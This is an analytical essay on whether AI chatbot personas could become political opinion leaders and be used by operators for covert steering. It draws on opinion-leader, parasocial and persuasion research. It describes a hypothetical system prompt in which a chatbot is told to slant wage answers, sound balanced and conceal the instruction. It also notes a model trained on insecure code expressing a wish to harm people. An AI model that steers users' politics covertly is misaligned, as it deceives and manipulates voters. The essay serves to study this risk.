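# Chatbot personas as opinion leaders and the risk of engineered political steering

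## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Each has a *persona*, meaning a character, voice and name that stay much the same from one conversation to the next. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for work, study and household questions, and some also ask about politics.

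Researchers of political communication noticed that many people depend on an *opinion leader*, someone who selects and interprets political information for them and whose view they tend to adopt. Researchers of broadcasting described the *parasocial relationship*, a lasting sense of closeness that people feel to a media figure who does not know them. A chatbot persona that talks privately with each user every day might become an opinion leader to whom users also feel this closeness. The worry is that its *operator* (the company, campaign, state or person that decides how the chatbot behaves) could then use it to shift users' politics without telling them.

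Asking a chatbot for help with voting is already ordinary. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours on a September evening in 2026 going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He already used the chatbot for meal planning and job hunting. He told it which party he usually votes for and why, then compared the Senate candidates with its help.

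### The argument in steps

Written out, the worry is a chain of six premises and a conclusion:

1. Intermediaries whom people trust shape their political opinions.
2. Attachment to an intermediary strengthens that influence.
3. Chatbots now hold such a place for many people.
4. Conversations with chatbots change political opinions.
5. An operator can set the direction of the change.
6. Users do not notice.
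7. Therefore an operator could steer the politics of many people.

Premises 1 to 6 are empirical claims that could be false, and each is tested below. The conclusion is about what an operator could do, so it doesn't require proof that anyone has done it. It does require the premises to hold for the same people in the same sort of conversation, which is harder to satisfy than it looks.

Take premises 3 and 4. The evidence for premise 3 comes from everyday use. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to survey figures from the Pew Research Center that NPR cites. On the eve of the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were recommending candidates.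 Most of what people bring to a chatbot is not political, however, and when it is, they mostly want a job done. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated an opinion. (The conversations are not a representative sample. Some come from a site for comparing models, others from links that users chose to share.)

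The evidence for premise 4 comes mostly from experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for one side and pay people to talk with it. These conversations do shift opinions, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) the chatbots were more persuasive than elite debaters. But these results may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a ballot measure.

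The argument also depends on some premises more than others. Without premise 2 it survives in a simpler form, since a chatbot might change opinions through the facts it supplies even if users feel no affection for it. Without premise 6 it is much weaker, because people discount a source they think is partisan, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports. Premise 6 is not obviously true. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Still, a user can notice a slant without suspecting that somebody put it there, and many slants are faint. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) identifies the danger as small nudges that add up, such as a selective choice of facts or an assumption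 buried in the wording. It adds that how different personas might lessen the problem is understudied.

### What a chatbot persona consists of

A persona is the product of several layers, which different people may build at different times. The bottom layer is the language model. In *pre-training*, developers train it to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that predicting a forum argument well requires some understanding of the people arguing, so the model learns to simulate many characters. In *post-training*, developers refine one of these characters, the "Assistant", using dialogues between it and a user. They reinforce helpful and accurate replies and discourage bad ones.

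Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but it helps explain an odd result. Training a model to write insecure computer code can make it express a wish to harm people, apparently because the model generalises to the sort of character who would write such code. A natural extrapolation is that training a persona to take one side on wages might also bias its answers on taxes or unions.

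Developers can also use post-training to shape a model's character directly. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes *character training*, which rewards responses that reflect chosen values and traits. The company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and repeats this aim in its *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them.

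The system prompt is the easiest layer to change. Prompting a character "gets shockingly far, but not stable", according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on shaping models' personalities; traits that developers train into the model last better. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its consumer apps, which let Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compare two versions. According to a machine-written summary that Willison includes, the newer version drops rules against inviting users to continue the conversation and against thanking them for reaching out. Both rules bear on users' attachment to the chatbot, and deleting them affects the prompt for every user of the app at once, though the comparison doesn't show whether Claude's manner changed. The published text is also only part of the prompt. When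 Willison questioned the chatbot, it listed further blocks of instructions, including ones on memory, past chats and web search.

*Memory* carries facts and preferences from earlier chats into new ones. It makes the persona seem like the same acquaintance each time and provides material for tailoring answers to the user. *Web search* gives the model information about events after its training data end, which is important in an election. Anthropic tested two of its models with more than 600 prompts about the 2026 midterms, and they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. What a voter reads about a current ballot measure therefore depends on both the model and the pages the search returns. Johns Hopkins researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources, so it is hard to know what biases shape the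 answers.

### Persuasion, slant and steering

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot, "Should I vote for the measure that raises the state minimum wage to $18?" and the reply favours one side. This could have several quite different causes.

The voter may be on the Yes campaign's website, where a chatbot bearing the campaign's name replies that the raise would help cashiers pay their rent and deserves a Yes. This is *open persuasion*, an attempt to change someone's view by a source whose aim is evident or stated. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) had survey respondents imagine a similar AI campaign chatbot, which uses persuasion techniques and adapts its arguments to whatever they tell it. These tactics are strong, but the persuasion is still open because the person knows whose chatbot it is.

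Or the voter asks a general-purpose assistant whose operator has no interest in the measure. The reply has three paragraphs on higher pay and one sentence on possible job losses, because the training text happened to lean that way. A *slant* is a tilt of answers toward one political side, whatever its cause. This one is an *unintended slant*. Anthropic marks its models down when they defend one position at length and give the other a single sentence.

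A *personalised slant* varies with what the chatbot knows or infers about the user. If the assistant has a memory, a café owner who asks the question might read mostly about payroll costs, while a cashier who sends the same words reads mostly about take-home pay. This can happen without anyone planning it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists "user escalation" among the forms of bias it measures, meaning language that mirrors and amplifies the stance in the user's own prompt.

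But an answer can vary with the user without being slanted. During Japan's lower-house election of February 2026, researchers gave voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and asked each to recommend a party. Stanford FSI reports that policy positions in the profile shifted the choice of party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details shifted it by only 0.5 to 7. A voting guide is supposed to match a party to a voter's stated policies, but it is harder to defend recommending different parties to people who have the same policy positions and different backgrounds.

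*Engineered steering* is a slant that an operator sets on purpose to move users' politics without telling them. For example, an operator who wants the measure to fail could add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to lead with job losses when wages come up, sound even-handed, and not mention the instruction. The voter would then read a calm reply that cites three studies about layoffs and briefly acknowledges the other side. The steering can also be personalised, so that the café owner and the cashier read different reasons to vote No.

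An engineered reply could match an accidentally slanted one word for word. In the engineered case, the operator intends the slant and does not disclose it, but the text of the reply shows neither fact. Researchers can therefore establish a slant by recording and scoring a chatbot's answers, but they need other evidence, such as the system prompt, to establish steering.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rules for its models, repeats a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outside developers who build on the same models may explicitly set a point of view, within safety limits. A broader promise in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies to them, that the company will not allow the use of its models for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes.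 A chatbot with an openly conservative or socialist voice is compatible with both promises, but the minimum-wage prompt above is not.

### How researchers measure a change of opinion

To test whether chatbots change people's political views, researchers use *random assignment*, in which chance decides who has the persuasive conversation (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation. Simply asking chatbot users whether their views have changed would prove little, because people who discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who do not, and opinions also shift with the news.

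Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statements again. The effect is the treatment group's average rating afterwards minus the control group's. If both groups begin at 50, and the treatment group ends at 56 and the control group at 52, the effect is 4 *percentage points*, because the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion.

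What an experiment can test depends on what its control group does. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) assigned people at random to a placebo, a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with the placebo tests whether it persuades at all, while comparing it with the advertisement tests whether it persuades more than what campaigns already do. For engineered steering, a third comparison, between a slanted chatbot and a balanced one, would be the most informative, because the user would have asked a chatbot either way.

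Studies use different scales. In one experiment that Scientific American describes, Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, while *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* scored belief in economic misconceptions from 0 to 4. To compare results, researchers divide each effect by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, an effect of 4 points is 0.16 SD. On a 0 to 4 scale with an SD of 1.25, an effect of 0.2 points is also 0.16 SD.

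A rating taken minutes after a conversation cannot show whether the change lasts, and some people may give the answer they think the researchers want. In a *follow-up survey*, researchers ask the same people the same question again later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with the model GPT-4o remained after one month. At that rate, an 8-point shift would shrink to about 3 points. People who drop out partway can also distort the comparison. In these experiments, 2% to 4% of participants dropped out, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that those people had not changed their minds.

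None of these effects is a share of votes. Imagine 100 voters who rate the minimum-wage measure from 0 to 100 and vote Yes if their rating is above 50. A chatbot raises every rating by exactly 4 points.

| Voters | Rating before | Rating after | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 19 | No | No |
| 11 | 40 | 44 | No | No |
| 2 | 48 | 52 | No | Yes |
| 47 | 80 | 84 | Yes | Yes |

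The 4-point average shift changes only two votes. Average support rises from about 49 to about 53, past the midpoint of the scale, but the measure still fails by 51 votes to 49. Ten votes would have changed if ten voters had started at 48, and none if nobody had started just below the midpoint. The average shift is also 4 if ten voters move 40 points each and the other ninety do not move. In that case, ten votes change if those ten people went from 30 to 70, and none if they went from 55 to 95.

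## Opinion leaders, and whether a chatbot can be one

Researchers first described opinion leaders in a study of the 1940 American presidential election. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wanted to find out how people decide whom to vote for, and how newspapers and radio affect the decision. The best-known idea in their 1944 book, *The People's Choice*, is the *two-step flow of communication*. Opinion leaders follow the news closely and pass it on, with their own interpretation, to friends, relatives and workmates who follow it less.

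### The Erie County and Decatur studies

Lowery and De Fleur describe the 1940 study's method in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*. The team chose Erie County, Ohio, which had about 43,000 inhabitants and had voted much like the rest of the country in every presidential election that century. In May, interviewers visited every fourth house. From the roughly 3,000 people they reached, the team drew four matched groups of 600. They interviewed one group, the main panel, every month until November. They reinterviewed each of the other groups only once, in July, August or October, to check whether repeated interviews changed people's answers, and found few differences.

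The team interviewed people monthly, so it could ask what had led to a change of mind soon after it happened. Elihu Katz, who worked on the later studies, set out what they learned in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), a review that Schramm (1960) reprinted in the anthology *Mass Communications*. People who decided late or switched sides mentioned other people's influence more often than everyone else did. On an average day, more people talked about the election than heard a campaign speech or read an editorial. The team also asked respondents whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked them for political advice. Those it identified as opinion leaders from their answers used radio, newspapers and magazines more than the rest.

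From there the researchers inferred that "ideas often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders" and then to less active people. This went beyond their evidence. They had sampled individuals at random, so their sample rarely included both an adviser and the person who took the advice. They could compare self-described advisers with other people but could not show that any advice had passed between the two groups. As Katz's review points out, the leaders might have influenced only each other.

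In 1945 and 1946, the Decatur study asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about recent decisions on household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. When a woman named someone who had influenced her, researchers tried to interview that person. They also tried to interview the people whom women claimed to have advised. About two-thirds of these supposed recipients confirmed that the conversation had taken place, and about 80% of those confirmed that they had received advice. Recipients therefore fully confirmed only about 53% of the claims, and the rate was considerably lower for public affairs than for shopping or fashion. Some recipients may have forgotten, but a count of self-declared leaders probably overstates how much political advice people take.

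Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results in 1955 in *Personal Influence*. The women reported that other people affected their decisions more often and more effectively than any of the mass media did. But this comparison covered shopping, fashion and films, so the evidence that personal influence affects votes more than the media do still came mainly from Erie County.

A later study of doctors avoided some of these weaknesses. Researchers interviewed doctors in four Midwestern cities and asked which colleagues they saw socially, discussed cases with and turned to for advice. They used pharmacy records to date each doctor's first prescription of a new drug, so the outcome did not depend on anyone's memory. Doctors whom colleagues often named as friends or discussion partners adopted the drug earlier. Their connections predicted adoption better than their age, their medical school or how many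 journals they read. Well-connected doctors may have differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that the connections caused the early adoption. The researchers suggested that these doctors heard about new treatments sooner and that the support of colleagues made them feel safer taking a risk.

### What made someone an opinion leader

Katz's review groups the qualities of opinion leaders under who they are, what they know and whom they know.

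Opinion leaders in Decatur got some of their knowledge from the media, and they used more of the media that covered their own subject, such as fashion or public affairs, than other people did. But interest in a subject was not enough to make someone a leader. A young unmarried woman was much more likely to influence others on fashion than an older married woman who cared about clothes just as much. The researchers attributed this to the younger woman knowing more people who shared her interest and might ask her opinion.

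Most leaders resembled their followers. The Erie County team found leaders in almost equal proportions in every class and occupation, and a similar study of the 1948 election in Elmira, New York, found that people mostly discussed the campaign with others of similar age, occupation and political opinion. Public affairs in Decatur were a partial exception, because leaders on that subject were concentrated in the highest social group and there was slight evidence that they influenced people of lower status.

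Their influence was also usually limited to one subject. Older women with large families led opinion on household shopping, and young unmarried women led it on fashion and films.

Opinion leaders did not seem to be out to persuade anyone. *The People's Choice* gave this as one reason a conversation might change a vote when a newspaper would not. Politics often comes up while people are talking about something else, so the listener has little reason to be on guard. The speaker can also adapt to objections, and is someone the listener already knows and trusts.

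Some of this influence may have been social pressure rather than advice. Families, friends and co-workers tended to share the same politics. In the two election studies, most of the people who changed their voting intentions had earlier planned to vote differently from their family or friends. They may have heard good arguments from these people, or they may have wanted to stop disagreeing with them.

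### Objections to the two-step flow

An early objection to the two-step flow hypothesis was that people hear most news directly from the mass media. In 1960 the researchers Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson urged caution in using the hypothesis to describe how people first learn of an event. In another study, two-thirds of respondents said they had first learned of something from the mass media rather than from another person. Defenders responded by narrowing the hypothesis to cover influence rather than information. People may learn about a tax proposal from the radio and still rely on a friend to decide whether it is a good one. The narrower version is the one that matters for chatbots.

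The sociologist Todd Gitlin's *Media Sociology* (1978) made a broader attack on the two-step flow, which he treated as probably the most influential theory in media research. He thought it had led researchers to underestimate the media, because they looked for short-term changes of opinion and missed the media's power to keep opinions as they were. He also regarded opinion leaders as mere channels for media messages. Katz replied in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld* (1987) that an opinion leader is an active gatekeeper who chooses and interprets what to pass on. Advertisers can buy time on a radio station, but Katz added that they and politicians find opinion leaders much harder to reach than the mass media.

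Other critics accept that the two-step flow once existed but think society has since changed. According to Bennett and Iyengar (2008), it reflected a country in which many people belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations, and interpreted media messages through those groups. Bennett and Manheim (2006), in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, argue that communicators now target refined messages directly at individuals. They attribute this *one-step flow* to new technology and changes in how individuals relate to society.

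Social media data show that some people get news directly from outlets, while others get it through one or more intermediaries. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (Serafino, Clemente and colleagues, 2024) traced how links to news articles spread on Twitter around the 2020 presidential election. It reduced millions of retweets to the most likely routes from news outlets to users. About 5% of accounts in this network were one step from the outlet, 55% were two steps away and 39% were three. At the second step, politicians and people affiliated with news outlets who had great online influence supplied 31% of the connections, and those without it supplied 10%. Other influencers supplied 27.5%, and ordinary users 31.2%.

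Serafino and colleagues conclude that traditional opinion leaders, by which they mean politicians and media figures, have lost ground unless they have become influencers themselves. The opinion leaders of Erie County, by contrast, were ordinary people with an interest in politics, and their closest equivalents on Twitter are the ordinary users who supplied nearly a third of the connections. A retweet also shows only that someone passed an article on, not that anyone changed their mind, and the data leave out people who read the news without sharing it.

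By the end of his career, Katz himself thought researchers should abandon the concept of opinion leaders because they had such trouble identifying them.

### Leaders with mass audiences

A YouTube personality may have a million followers and still talk to them about both a breakup and a carbon tax in the same video. Such a person is neither a neighbour nor a conventional celebrity. *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm* (Harff, Stehr and Schmuck, 2025) therefore tries to repair the concept by sorting opinion leaders by two properties. The first is status, which depends on audience size and on whether the leader built that audience alone or with help from institutions such as television stations. The second is how personal their communication is, meaning how much they reveal about their own lives and respond to followers.

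This produces three types of leader. The last row of the table applies the same two properties to a general-purpose chatbot.

| Type | Example | Audience | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional leader | A well-informed friend | Small, personally known | Two-way and private |
| Proximal mass leader | A social media influencer | Large, mostly self-built | Reveals private life, replies to followers as a group |
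| Distant mass leader | A television anchor | Large, built with institutions | Reveals little, seldom replies |
| Chatbot | ChatGPT | Very large, built by a company | Replies to every user individually, has no private life to reveal |

Harff and colleagues note that their scheme can also cover non-human characters, such as the virtual influencer Lil Miquela, so being artificial does not rule a chatbot out. But a chatbot fits the scheme awkwardly, because they assume that a leader with a mass audience cannot keep up a one-to-one exchange with each follower. A chatbot has a larger audience than most television anchors and still holds a personal conversation with each user.

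They expect followers to be more open to influence from leaders who seem close and similar to them. On that view, a chatbot's individual replies would increase its influence, while its status as a famous product of a large company would reduce it. But they say their assumptions come mainly from qualitative research, and they call for systematic comparisons between the types. A later section covers experiments with human influencers that test part of this.

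### Testing a chatbot against the criteria

Some health researchers already want AI to become an opinion leader. *Introducing "Health Communication AI"*, a 2024 proposal by Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks, begins with the problem of medical misinformation. Health campaigns have long worked through opinion leaders because communities trust them, consider them experts and feel close to them. Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks argue that social media influencers have the same advantages and that AI could acquire them too. Unlike human communicators, AI could then talk to millions of people at once. The proposal cites early research in which patients sometimes preferred empathetic replies written by AI to those written by doctors. In a Google study, patient actors and specialist physicians rated a language model above primary care doctors for empathy, perceived honesty and accuracy in text conversations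 about a diagnosis.

These results show how people rate a chatbot's answers, but not whether they adopt its views, as an opinion leader's followers do. Health is also an easier case than politics. Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks want unbiased experts to help design and train the models, and on many medical questions experts largely agree about what patients should hear. No comparable group could decide what a chatbot should tell voters about the minimum wage. Still, the proposal describes the mechanism that worries critics of political chatbots, in which an institution chooses a message and a trusted conversational partner delivers it to everyone. Whether a chatbot could do this in politics depends on how many of an opinion leader's qualities it has.

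A chatbot passes on knowledge much as the opinion leaders of Erie County passed on what they read in newspapers. It draws on far more material than the user has read, selects a few points and explains them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, notes that journalists have caught chatbots inventing electoral races and misidentifying candidates. But an opinion leader only has to seem better informed than the person asking, and a chatbot often will if it gives a fluent, detailed answer about an obscure state senate race.

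**Availability.** A chatbot is always available. In Decatur, sociable people were more likely to be leaders on every subject, partly because others could easily consult them. But a friend can also bring up the election unprompted. This is how politics reaches people with little interest in it, whom the two-step flow was supposed to explain. A chatbot mostly responds to questions. The conversations Zu classified suggest that few of those questions are political, so chatbots may have the most influence on people who already care enough to ask.

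Most chatbot answers show no evident motive. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put political questions to their own accounts. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. (McQue reported chatbots recommending candidates, so other chatbots or other questions may produce blunter advice.) A neighbour can seem disinterested too, but people who ask her about a wage proposal probably know whether she owns a shop or belongs to a union, and can allow for it. Chatbot users usually cannot see the operator's instructions, so they know much less about what might bias the answers.

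**Similarity.** A chatbot has no age, job or social class, but it can come to sound more like its user. The Princeton researchers had participants ask each question twice with ChatGPT's memory and personalisation switched on and twice with them off. The judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). With these features on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 SD, or about a tenth of a point on that scale.

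That average is very small, but individual answers differed more. One Democrat asked about Michigan's Senate race and said that protecting democracy mattered most. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Memory may not account for the whole difference in a single case, since ChatGPT's answers vary each time. Still, the average suggests that a chatbot can pick up some of its user's political outlook, even though it shares none of the circumstances that usually produce one.

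Chatbots differ sharply from the opinion leaders in Decatur, who generally led on only one subject. The West Virginia voter in NPR's report asked the same chatbot about his meals, his job hunt and his ballot. In Decatur he would probably have consulted different people about each. Perhaps people trust an adviser only on subjects where they can see a qualification, such as a large family for household shopping. In that case, good recipes would not lead people to trust a chatbot on tax policy. Or perhaps people in Decatur went to different advisers because no single neighbour knew about everything, and a chatbot that seems to know about everything removes that need. The Decatur data cannot show which explanation is right, because the town had no such adviser.

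A chatbot does not belong to the user's family, workplace or church. It can argue against voting for the other party, but a user who disagrees with it doesn't risk friction with relatives or friends. If much of the personal influence in 1940 was pressure to agree with family and friends, a chatbot lacks an important part of it. A chatbot also escapes a restraint on human leaders. Katz's review notes that leaders tend to be the most conformist members of their groups, upholding whatever values the group cares about. A union man who began repeating the employer's arguments would presumably lose his standing quickly, because his workmates would notice and talk about it. Chatbot conversations are private, so if an operator changed a persona's political tone, users would have few chances to compare what it had told them.

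Erie County had many opinion leaders, spread across every class and occupation, and nobody controlled them. A mistaken or partisan leader could mislead some friends and relatives while another misled people in the opposite direction. Katz's review makes a similar point about fashion in Decatur, where one woman's change from style A to style B might cancel out another's change from B to A. A slant in a chatbot that one operator runs across millions of conversations does not cancel out in this way, because it can push all of them in the same direction.

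Chatbots can do the opposite of what Katz described in his reply to Gitlin. Opinion leaders protected people from organised persuasion partly because politicians and advertisers could not easily reach them, but an operator can change what its chatbot says by editing the system prompt. To the user, the conversation resembles the second step of a two-step flow, in which someone knowledgeable explains the news. An operator who wants to steer users can use that conversation as a one-step flow, delivering a chosen message directly to each of them.

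Schramm thought the power of the mass media depended on whether one point of view had a monopoly and on how strong families, schools and churches remained as outside influences. Neither condition currently gives a chatbot operator complete power, because several large companies offer competing chatbots and friends still influence users. These limits weaken if each person uses only one chatbot, or asks it the questions they used to ask friends.

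A chatbot therefore has the informational qualities of an opinion leader but few of the social ones. How much this limits its influence depends on why people followed opinion leaders, and the early studies cannot separate the reasons. The study of doctors suggested both that well-connected doctors were better informed and that they felt supported by their colleagues. Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot alone largely remove the group, and so show how much influence remains without it.

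### How many people consult chatbots about politics

Estimates of political use vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites two surveys from 2026. The Pew Research Center estimated that 8% of American adults had used AI for election-related information, while a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center put the share at 40%. In a country with roughly 270 million adults, those shares represent about 22 million and 108 million people.

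The Princeton researchers attribute the gap to how the surveys asked the question. For example, someone who once asked a chatbot for a polling station's opening hours might say yes to a broad question about using AI for anything connected with an election, but no to a narrower one about getting election news from chatbots. Timing may also have contributed, since Pew published its figure in June, when many voters had not yet looked at their November ballot.

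Some people also read AI-written political information without deciding to consult a chatbot. In a 2025 Pew survey that the researchers cite, 65% of Americans said they at least sometimes saw AI summaries in search results. Surveys of chatbot use may not count these encounters. A search summary can select and interpret information as an opinion leader does, but it has no persona and usually no continuing conversation, so reading one is weaker evidence that people treat a chatbot as an adviser.

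Even the 40% estimate is compatible with the small share of political conversations that Zu found, because the surveys count people and Zu counted conversations. Someone who has 500 conversations with a chatbot in a year and asks about a ballot measure in one of them counts as a political user in a survey, even though only 0.2% of their conversations are political. Few people in Erie County would have called a neighbour their political adviser after asking them a single question. But one conversation in the week before an election could matter more than fifty conversations held that spring.

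None of these figures measures trust. People can consult a chatbot for information without letting it decide for them. The favourable ratings in medical studies may not carry over to politics, given the left-leaning slant that users reported to Hall and his coauthors. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT is biased might still use it to find out when the polls close or to summarise a tax proposal, while discounting anything that sounds like advice.

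A survey can identify opinion leadership only if it records what people did with the chatbot's answer. The West Virginia voter would count as a user in either survey. ChatGPT acted as his opinion leader only if he would have voted differently without it, and finding that out requires comparing him with similar voters who did not ask it.

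## Parasocial attachment to media figures and its political effects

The opinion leaders of Erie County knew the people they influenced. Radio and television allowed a one-sided version of that acquaintance. In 1956 the American researchers Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl observed that presenters addressed their audience as if chatting with a friend, and that many viewers responded as if they knew the presenter. They called such a figure a "persona", a word now also used for chatbots. Viewers could count on the persona to appear regularly and stay in character. But the performer controlled the exchange, and a viewer who disliked it could do little except stop watching.

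The marketing study *Sequential mediation of parasocial relationships for purchase intention* (2023) summarises their account, in which the feeling of friendship develops over time and grows stronger when the communication resembles ordinary conversation.

### What counts as parasocial

*Parasocial interaction* is a viewer's sense of exchange with a media figure, and it lasts only as long as the video. For example, a woman who posts cooking videos several times a week looks into the camera and asks whether the onions are brown yet, and a viewer at the stove answers her. If the viewer wonders on the bus the next day whether the cook's father is out of hospital, the viewer has a *parasocial relationship*, which continues between videos. The interaction can happen without the relationship. TikTok's opening page often shows people creators they have never seen before, who seem to talk to them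 personally for thirty seconds.

Fandom is enthusiasm for someone's work, and often for the company of other enthusiasts. A fan might own all the cook's books and argue about her sourdough in an online forum without thinking of her as a friend. Another viewer might trust her oven temperatures because she trained as a pastry chef, but feel nothing for her. Real followers tend to mix these attitudes. Hasell and Chinn (2025), in *Influence You Can Trust?*, note that followers often see influencers as credible experts who are similar to themselves. Evidence that people trust an influencer therefore doesn't by itself show that they feel attached.

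Researchers measure attachment with questionnaires. In 1985 Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell published the best-known scale, on which viewers of local television news rated how much they agreed with statements about their favourite newscaster, for example that the newscaster was like an old friend. They called it a measure of parasocial interaction, but several of its items, such as one about missing the newscaster during holidays, describe a lasting relationship. In 2011 Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn published a scale that focuses on the interaction itself. Viewers report whether they felt that the performer was aware of them and reacted to them.

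High scores on such a scale may go along with agreement even without persuasion, because people may warm to a presenter whose politics they already share.

### How closeness might persuade

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, suggest several ways closeness could change political opinions. Followers who find a creator authentic and relatable may trust the creator and check less of what they hear. They may also argue back less. A viewer who opposes a higher minimum wage will start listing objections when a politician calls for one, but may just listen when a cook they follow tells a funny story about her first pay cheque. Closeness can also hold people's attention. Someone who avoids the news may watch a minute about wages because it comes with a recipe.

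Political messaging from influencers could also backfire. Chmel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and York of people who had long commented frequently on particular influencers' Instagram posts. When those influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict, these loyal followers disengaged from them.

### A field experiment during the 2024 election

To test whether creators change political opinions over months, Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August 2024 they randomly assigned participants to groups. Most participants received recommendations for five creators they did not already follow. An algorithm chose the five from a pool of 20 to suit each person's interests.

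The pools differed in how often their creators posted about politics. *Political creators* covered news and current affairs from a progressive and often partisan angle, and 77% of their videos were political. *Mostly apolitical creators* posted about subjects such as food, fashion and celebrities, and 20% of their videos were political. *Non-political creators* served as a placebo, though 10% of their videos still counted as political because the definition included anything about government or current affairs.

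All the mostly apolitical creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that paid them to make about ten fact-checked videos each on climate, democracy, the economy or public health. These videos endorsed no candidate but carried liberal messages, for instance that corporate power contributes to inflation. The initiative supplied information and feedback, while the creators chose which of its issues to cover and spoke in their own voices. The experiment resembles the feared use of chatbots in that an organisation shapes a political message and a familiar figure delivers it. (A later section covers the rules on when creators must disclose such payments.) The research team included managers of the initiative, who helped to design the experiment but had no access to the data.

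Recommendations alone had a modest effect on what people watched. The main results therefore concern participants whom the researchers also paid to watch attentively, roughly 360 for each type of creator. Every two weeks, these participants could earn $20 by correctly answering at least four of five questions about their creators' videos. The questions covered non-political details so that the quiz would not teach anyone about politics.

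Two other groups received no recommendations. The control group received nothing, and the second group received a text message and an email every two weeks summarising the initiative's messages.

The payments got participants to watch the videos. Those who took the quizzes reported watching 11 to 15 videos per creator over the whole period. Among those who shared their YouTube histories, the average was 6 to 8 videos per creator on YouTube alone. But they watched 9.5 times as much in weeks when a quiz was open, so some of this viewing was probably preparation for the quizzes rather than a sign of attachment to the creators.

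### What changed

Participants answered surveys in the week before the election and again in January 2025. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more liberal the two groups with progressive creators were than the control and placebo groups. Bold marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Mostly apolitical creators vs control | Mostly apolitical creators vs placebo | Political creators vs control | Political creators vs placebo |
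|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy views, before the election | 0.05 | **0.15** | 0.03 | **0.12** |
| Policy views, January | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Donations, January | **0.21** | **0.19** | **0.15** | **0.13** |
| All political positions, before the election | 0.04 | **0.11** | **0.08** | **0.15** |
| All political positions, January | 0.08 | 0.09 | **0.10** | **0.11** |

The donations are the most convincing result. Participants could choose up to two of ten organisations to receive $100, and the researchers paid out 50 of these choices at random. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people with mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among people with political ones. Compared with the placebo group, the differences were 7 and 3 points respectively, and the 3-point difference is not statistically significant.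 The donation scores in the table also take gifts to conservative causes into account, and on those scores both creator groups differ significantly from the placebo group.

Participants also learned more about current events. Before the election, the control group correctly answered 43% of questions about political news that the initiative's videos had not covered. Followers of political creators scored 19 points higher, and followers of mostly apolitical creators scored 10 points higher. After Chmel and colleagues corrected for making 94 comparisons, the gains in knowledge and donations were the most robust findings. They estimated up to a 30% chance of a false positive for the attitude results that had looked significant.

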